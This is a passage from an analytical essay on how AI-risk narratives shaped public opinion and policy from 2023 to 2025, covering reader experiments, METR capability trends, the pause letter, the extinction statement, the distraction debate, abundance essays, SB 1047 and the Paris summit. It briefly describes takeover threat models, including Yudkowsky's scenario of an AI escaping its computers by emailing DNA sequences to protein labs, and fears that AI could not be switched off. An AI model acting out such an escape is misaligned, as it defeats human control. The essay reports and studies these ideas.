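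This part of the experiment has a weaker design than the rest. The researchers compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, without a control group, so some people may have guessed what the articles were supposed to make them think and answered accordingly. The articles also kept their original wording, including human-like phrases. The four other groups offer a rough check. Their ratings of AI's effect on society rose slightly, by 0.05 to 0.13 points, so answering the question twice is unlikely to have caused the drop on its own.

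That comparison matters more for the fear of losing control, where the researchers found no clear change among Doomsday readers. Agreement fell in every group because the later questions were more extreme than the earlier ones. One was whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. But agreement fell by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, compared with 0.29 and 0.41 among people who read neutral articles about language models, and about 0.7 among those who read about recommendation systems. The frightening articles may have kept fear of a takeover higher than it would otherwise have been, and a before-and-after test would not show this.

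People who read about language models were more worried about control than people who read about recommendation systems, whether the wording was neutral or human-like. One of the language-model articles was about how nobody fully understands these systems. The experiment was not designed to test this comparison, and the articles differed in many ways, but the pattern fits the idea that unexplained behavior worries people more than human-like verbs do.

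After reading, participants also described a picture of a chat between a person and a chatbot. The paper reports "strong evidence" that Doomsday readers used more human-like language in these descriptions, but the printed Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard. In the next paragraph, the paper calls a slightly larger factor, 2.893, weak. Unless the number is a misprint, the experiment does not establish that frightening articles make people write about AI as if it were human.

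### What the systems can do

If wording has little effect and few people think present AI is conscious, resemblance to humans doesn't fully explain the fear. Good's and Bostrom's arguments depend on how capable machines become, not on how human they seem, and researchers can measure some of that capability.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it in units of human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then give the tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

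P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half. So h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of completing. This length is measured in human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

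In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

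The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the figures to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

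A more serious doubt is whether success on such tasks carries over to ordinary work. Companies also use software that checks answers automatically to train models, so models should be best at these tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

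How reassuring this is depends on whether the gap is growing. If horizons for real work doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would delay them by about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, so the gap is widening and the delay would be much longer.

Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI that can design better AI. METR tested a small part of this work by asking models to design new AI evaluations, a job its own researchers do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish, because no program can score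 the results, so people have to judge them.

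## The warnings of 2023 and the charge of distraction

Before 2023, mainly academics, a few nonprofits and members of specialist web forums discussed whether AI could wipe out humanity. In November 2023, officials from 28 countries met at an English country house to discuss, among other things, how people might lose control of AI. Most of the events that brought the subject to governments took place within nine weeks in the spring of 2023.

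### The pause letter and the *Time* article

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly.

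The letter's main image is loss of control. The signers described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. They asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. They compared AI with other technologies that society had held back, which a footnote lists as human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The signers also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and they promised a long "AI summer" of benefits if developers slowed down.

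Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the letter's first day, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total had reached 27,565 by early May. No lab paused. Six months after its release, the physicist Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom".

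Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He told readers to picture such an AI as an alien civilization that thinks millions of times faster than people do, and suggested that it might escape from its computers by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins on demand. He also quoted an email from his partner about a girl named Nina, who had just lost a tooth and who they feared would not live to grow up. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrikes on data centers if necessary.

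In 2008 Yudkowsky had warned that added details make a story more convincing but less probable. The laboratory in his article is such a detail, but his argument does not depend on it, because he claimed only that a much more intelligent opponent would find some way to win. The child gives readers one person to picture instead of eight billion, much as the survey respondents in the first section seem to have pictured one oil-soaked bird.

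The article came up at a White House press briefing within a day. A reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter and then read out the article's line about everyone dying (White House, 2023). Reporters laughed, and she thanked him "for the drama". She had nothing to announce, and pointed to a blueprint for AI rights that the administration had released in October 2022. The blueprint came out before ChatGPT, so it can't have been a response to the letter or the article.

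### Hinton and the Senate hearing

On May 1, 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Hinton had helped invent the methods behind modern neural networks, and until recently had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 or more years away. He also warned about loss of control, but many people found his warning newsworthy because of who he was. He was hard to describe as an outsider who did not understand the technology or as an executive with a product to sell.

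Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. Hinton's announcement probably did not prompt the meeting, because it came so shortly before. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), at Oxford, replied to Hinton and the pause letter that people should recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had warned for years about risks that were already present.

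The Senate hearing on May 16 is often remembered for OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's request that Congress regulate his industry. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for international control. Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, because job losses were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman replied about jobs, and said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear.

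When extinction came up at the hearing, a senator immediately turned it into a question about jobs. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system that September, following fairly directly from Altman's testimony, but Congress did not create the licensing agency.

### One sentence about extinction

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names. According to Undark, the signers included a sitting member of Congress.

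The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains no scenario, so it avoids the problem of too many details. People could sign it while disagreeing about how AI might kill everyone, or how likely that was. Its stated purpose is to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. In the smoke experiment described earlier, people stayed in their seats because nobody around them reacted. A worried researcher who sees several hundred signatures learns that other people are worried too.

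Pandemics and nuclear war are familiar and dreaded, and governments already spend money on both. Comparing AI to them therefore gave officials a ready idea of what taking AI seriously would mean. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that decades of films made nuclear war the template for fears that technology will end the world. The statement's signers had agreed only on the priority of the risk of extinction from AI, but the press release's headline made a claim about its size, putting it "on scale with nuclear war".

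*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, asks why the statement's list left out climate change, which had very likely already begun. It also argues that executives who believed their own systems or the next ones might kill everyone should shut down their data centers. This is a fair test of sincerity only for someone who thinks the danger is that close. A person who expects it in ten years, or who thinks a less careful competitor would take over, could sincerely sign the statement and keep working.

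### What governments did

Some official steps have a documented connection to the warnings. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI, like the one that advises governments on climate change. The following month Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in a speech announcing a government AI Safety Institute. He added that the most extreme risks were unlikely and that people should not lose sleep over them. Both leaders used the statement to justify their policies, though politicians also quote things to support decisions they have already made. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, and the account of that meeting already mentions "existential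 threats".

The British government focused the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, on the most capable models, especially the risks of misuse and loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments had accepted the subject, but in milder words, since the declaration refers to problems of control and not to extinction. It also covers bias and privacy.

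The documented link between these warnings and President Biden's executive order of October 30 is weaker. The order required companies to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and one of the dangers it lists is a model that evades human control. But it does not cite the pause letter or the extinction statement, and federal officials were working on AI policy before either appeared. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about. Reagan had watched *The Day After* there forty years earlier, and here too one anecdote cannot establish why a president acted. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned how software can clone a voice.

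The voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 also came after the warnings, but the warnings may not have caused them. ChatGPT had more than a hundred million users by then, and governments would probably have done something about AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### How much people talked about extinction

Several researchers have counted what journalists and politicians discussed, and they found that talk about AI had grown a great deal. Extinction was a small part of it, though a few front pages can make a subject seem to be everywhere.

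*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news coverage from before and after ChatGPT's release by identifying the type of situation each sentence describes, such as a person making a statement. After the release, coverage grew enormously and became more cautious and sometimes alarmist, whereas earlier research on decades of *New York Times* articles had found no negative bias. The method cannot establish that ChatGPT caused the change, and an alarmed article may be about cheating in schools rather than sudden upheaval. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins also found that impending danger was a prominent theme in British headlines from early 2023, but their category covers much more than extinction.

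For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders read Swedish opinion articles and sorted them by the kind of risk they discussed. Most had no central argument about risk. From January 2023 the number of articles rose sharply, with the largest rise in those about short-term risks, such as police use of unreliable face recognition. Articles about long-term risks increased only modestly. In one of these, the writer accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. The study covers only one country and one type of article, but it is the most direct of these counts because the coders separated long-term from short-term risks.

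After 2023, politicians increasingly discussed AI in connection with work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyzes speeches in 33 parliaments and finds that AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. The share of that AI speech connected with work grew from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying these shares shows that speech about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.19 to 0.57 percent of all substantive speech. The figures do not measure how often members of parliament mentioned extinction, but they make it unlikely that talk of extinction pushed jobs off the agenda.

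### The distraction thesis

The distraction thesis, the claim that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now, is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study published in August 2022, quotes an interviewee who praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Tegmark and Bostrom. The interviewee added that such stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there. The concern is that the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge risks by how easily they come to mind, can shape research priorities.

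The best-known version of this charge came three days after the pause letter, from four researchers whose 2021 paper on the dangers of language models is cited in the letter's first footnote. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that the letter ignored actual harms in favor of imagined ones. The actual harms they listed were exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future should be a main moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

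Gebru and colleagues were not entirely fair to the letter, whose signers had asked about propaganda and automation and had proposed watermarks, audits and legal liability. Gebru's group supported some of these proposals but thought the talk of powerful digital minds overshadowed them. They also described both a "utopia" and an "apocalypse" as fantasies that keep people from regulating companies.

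Their other objection, that such language exaggerates what the systems can do, has held up less well. The phrase "human-competitive intelligence" was easy to attack in 2023 because GPT-4 was far less reliable than its exam results suggested. After METR's results of November 2026, critics can no longer treat the capability itself as imaginary, although those results do not show that AI will escape human control.

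In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and suggested that it also helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Some people in the industry agreed that it was a distraction. In *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*, Aidan Gomez, a co-author of a paper behind the technology in chatbots, said before attending the British summit that talk of doomsday scenarios played down more immediate risks such as mass misinformation.

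The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, answered the editorial. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has a probability p. The precaution is worth taking on average when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

As the potential loss L grows, a smaller probability is enough to justify the precaution. Price's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

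A familiar objection is that this rule lets anyone demand anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, and the median in surveys of AI researchers has been around 5 percent. His rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger without study, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its time between that danger and biased software, a question *Nature* had also raised. Price thought regulators would have to handle both and should do so together.

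### Critics who repeat the hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, had described a related problem in 2021. He noticed that many critics accept a company's claims about how powerful its product is, but call that power harmful instead of good. For instance, a company may say that its software can read and steer people's minds, and a critic then warns that it can. Vinsel called this "criti-hype" because the criticism depends on the hype and spreads it. Vice later applied the term to warnings of AI doom in a podcast with him.

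Vinsel criticized more than warnings of doom. In a follow-up that the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes, he complained that progressive academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention rather than the technologies that do the most harm now. On this view, a scholar who switches from studying ordinary workplace software to the ethics of chatbots may also be influenced by advertising.

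The idea helps explain how a company's claims can gain credibility when its opponents repeat them. But it counts against a particular warning only if the claims are false. Someone who says a new drug is powerful and dangerous may be repeating the manufacturer's hype or may be right, and only tests of the drug can show which.

### Testing the thesis on readers

If warnings of extinction distract people, those who have just read such warnings should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024, with samples balanced for ideology and gender.

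Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

The participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized after the first study that this question mixed several things, so they added "likelihood", the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. The P values are adjusted because the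 researchers tested many hypotheses, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
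| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven numbers for immediate risks are positive, whereas the distraction thesis predicts negative ones. In the first study, people who read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm. They may have concluded that a technology able to end the world could also spread lies or take jobs.

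The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed the adjusted standard and is larger than any increase in the table. The third study did not reproduce it. Judging from the published figures, the third study's 95 percent interval runs from a drop of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a drop of 0.4 points looks unlikely. The designs also differed. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants in the third study rated all of them.

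People were already more worried about immediate harms than about an existential catastrophe. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential catastrophe threatens all of humanity. This fits the insensitivity to large numbers that psychologists have found elsewhere, and it is another sign that people may not feel the full seriousness of a warning of extinction.

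### Money, space and time

Participants read five headlines in one sitting, far fewer than they would see in a year of news, and rated the risks straight afterwards. A larger limitation is that rating scales don't force a choice between risks. A participant can give both extinction and bias a nine, but a ministry has to divide a fixed budget between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article gives effect sizes only for the ratings. Hoes worded the conclusion cautiously when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

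A newspaper can print more about extinction from AI without printing less about present harms, because its total coverage of AI can grow. If a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in a year, five of them about extinction, then 95 are about other AI topics, including present harms. If its coverage triples and the share about extinction rises to 20 percent, those other topics get 240 articles, a smaller share of the coverage but more than twice as many articles as before. Something like this probably happened after ChatGPT, when total coverage grew enough that almost every AI topic gained. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported for this reason, since attention to immediate harms held steady or grew. But nobody can observe how much attention those harms would have received without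 the warnings of 2023.

Senators have limited time for hearings, but they spent some of it on the present harms of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another was about deepfakes in elections. The number of hearings is weak evidence of results, however, because a subcommittee can hold a hearing on a problem and then do nothing about it.

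The Bletchley Park summit is the strongest example for the distraction thesis. The two-day event had room for few subjects and guests, and the British government gave priority to dangers from the most advanced models. In a joint letter, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity, saying it had marginalized the people AI already affected. Harris made a similar point in London on the first day, asking whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his health plan is not "existential for him".

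Even there, it is hard to say what the warnings displaced. Britain had promised £100 million in April 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, a month before the extinction statement. Without the fear of catastrophe, ministers might have spent the money on research into biased algorithms, help for British companies building models, or something unrelated to AI. A House of Lords committee nevertheless accepted the critics' concern, concluding in early 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the committee also said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

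## Promises of abundance and the turn against regulation, 2023 to 2025

On October 16, 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that is an example of an abundance narrative, a story in which AI development brings cures and wealth. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own versions a year later. Like the fears of sudden upheaval, these stories use concrete and emotional images, and people cited the same promises when they argued against regulating AI.

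### Cheap goods, long lives and a country of geniuses

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, called AI a "universal problem solver". He wanted societies to make intelligence and energy "too cheap to meter", a phrase the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission had used about electricity in 1954. Each would help produce the other, until all physical goods cost as little as pencils. He thought the human population could then grow to 50 billion or more and settle other planets. The factory director in *R.U.R.* had promised almost free goods a century earlier. Andreessen gave no dates or probabilities for these predictions, which makes them hard to check.

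Andreessen denied that he was a utopian or that his philosophy was political. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both points in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto's text supports him. Andreessen named socialism, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle, under which a new technology is held back until there is good evidence that it is safe, among his enemies. He also included "existential risk" among the slogans of what he called a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society.

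His strongest claim was that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is an argument about expected losses, like Price's argument for precaution, but Andreessen did not do the calculation. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. Suppose also that developers could use the year to reduce the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people by an amount d. The delay then saves lives on average if

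d × 8 billion > 30 million, or d > 0.4 percent

On these generous assumptions about AI's benefits, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion follows for someone who thinks the risk is close to zero or that a delay would not reduce it, but not for someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, or 0.5 points.

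OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more cautious about the risks but no less ambitious. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay from September 23, 2024, Altman (2024) predicted that people would eventually take for granted a repaired climate, a colony in space and the discovery of all of physics. He expected AI to change the labor market more slowly than most people thought. He said superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris, 2024). Three thousand days from the essay's date is late 2032, and five thousand is the middle of 2038.

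SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in the Senate, published a marked-up copy of the essay and called it a sales pitch. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wondered whether Altman meant the essay to help OpenAI close a funding round of more than $6 billion. The timing fits, but this was one of several guesses Siegler offered, and Altman would have needed to raise money even if his optimism was sincere.

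Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, published the most detailed of these essays, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. It describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026.

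Amodei's main prediction was that such a system would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thought a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. With far more talent, he argued, discoveries could come ten times as fast. He doubted they could come a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

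From this he derived a list of possible gains:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths
- cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

The last item has the weakest support. Amodei called it "on trend", because life expectancy had risen from about 40 to 75 years during the 20th century. But he acknowledged that this increase came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children. Preventing those deaths does not slow aging, so the trend is weak evidence about whether people can live to 150.

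He described a "dream scenario" for poor countries of 20 percent economic growth a year, twice the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the late 20th century. He wrote that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current level of output per person in 5 to 10 years. Output per person was about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $13,000 in China. At 20 percent growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so his estimate holds only at the long end of his range, and only if the population does not grow.

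Amodei wrote that he had included many details because a concrete vision does more for discussion than an abstract one full of qualifications. He may be right, but a detailed list of cures invites the conjunction fallacy as much as a detailed story of extinction does. He specified that he was describing what would happen "if everything goes right", but a reader who remembers the cures can easily forget that condition. Amodei had been wary of writing about the benefits, partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

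### The race with China

People who fear AI usually see delay as the safe choice. Proponents of the abundance narrative argue that delay does harm, because patients die while they wait for cures. In a third narrative, about a race with China, proponents warn that if democracies slow down, an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI first and use it to dominate them.

A single text can contain all these stories. Andreessen wrote that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War.

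The race story can also persuade people who take extinction seriously. They may think a dangerous technology is safer in their own country's hands than in a rival's, and so support building it faster. This table presents the argument as a simple game, with invented numbers for how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China slows down | China keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 3 | 0 |
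| US keeps going | 4 | 1 |

The United States gets a better result by continuing, whether China slows down (4 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). If China's leaders see the game the same way, both countries continue and each gets 1, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3.

The conclusion depends on the 4, the value of winning the race. If AI built in a hurry is likely to escape everyone's control, winning is worth less, say 2. The United States should then slow down if it can be confident that China will too, because slowing down together is worth 3, and keep going if it can't. In practice, each country would need a way to verify what the other is doing. Someone who treats the race as a reason to ignore safety is assuming that the winner would be able to control what it built.

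The race became much easier to picture in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. This was good evidence that Chinese developers were close behind, but it did not show whether China's government would accept limits if others did.

### California's SB 1047

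SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as an attack with mass casualties, and to be able to shut their models down. Michigan Public (2024) reported that legislators passed it overwhelmingly, so most of them evidently found the danger plausible enough to legislate against.

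Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's Brain research team, opposed California's AI safety bill, telling the *Financial Times* in June 2024 that it created massive liabilities for "science-fiction risks". Other critics, including Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, argued that the bill would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. They also warned that companies would stop sharing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

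Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face strict rules even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

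In a reply published by the California State Senate, Wiener accused Newsom of claiming both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough. These complaints are compatible, since a bad test can catch harmless systems and miss harmful ones. But the obvious remedy for leaving out small models was to extend the law to them, and the veto left developers of both large and small models without binding limits. Wiener also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked evidence, saying that leading AI researchers had helped to write it.

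The veto message alone cannot show how much lobbying mattered, because a governor who gave in to an industry would be unlikely to say so. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI's opposition came a little over a year after Altman asked Congress to license the most capable models. But financial interest doesn't explain every position, since the bill would probably also have restricted Anthropic and xAI, Musk's company.

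Newsom also announced that a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would help design a better law. According to Fortune (2024), Li was a vocal opponent of the bill and her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. This gave her a conflict of interest, though she was also one of the best-qualified people in the field.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also selects models by whether they took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Newsom had found that test unacceptable in itself, he should have rejected SB 53 too. The new bill placed a much lower burden on companies, which suggests that the burden mattered more to him in 2024 than he implied in his veto message. Near the start of that message, he had pointed out that California was home to 32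 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. However, his expert group had reported before he signed SB 53, and its advice may have changed his mind.

### The Paris summit

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and it sidelined discussion of AI's risks, according to Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The best-remembered speech came from the new American vice president, JD Vance, who began by saying that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He argued that restricting AI now would protect established companies and paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. He later added that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

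Vance made bold promises too. He compared AI to the steam engine, according to *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He also said that it would "never replace human beings" and would make workers more productive. He offered no evidence for "never", which would need as much support as a prediction that AI will take every job.

Vance also voiced fears about AI in the speech. According to The American Bazaar, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. Stancy (2025), in *'Deregulatory flavor'*, adds that Vance cautioned other governments against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries". He used these threats to explain why America had to stay ahead, though he dismissed concern about other dangers as hand-wringing.

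At the end of the summit, 61 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. China backed it, but the United States and Britain refused to sign (DW, 2025). The American refusal was consistent with Vance's speech. Britain's government, however, said the text was not clear enough about how countries would govern AI and did too little to address national security, so refusing to sign did not always mean opposing safety. Because the declaration set no binding limits, China's signature is weak evidence that it would slow its AI development.

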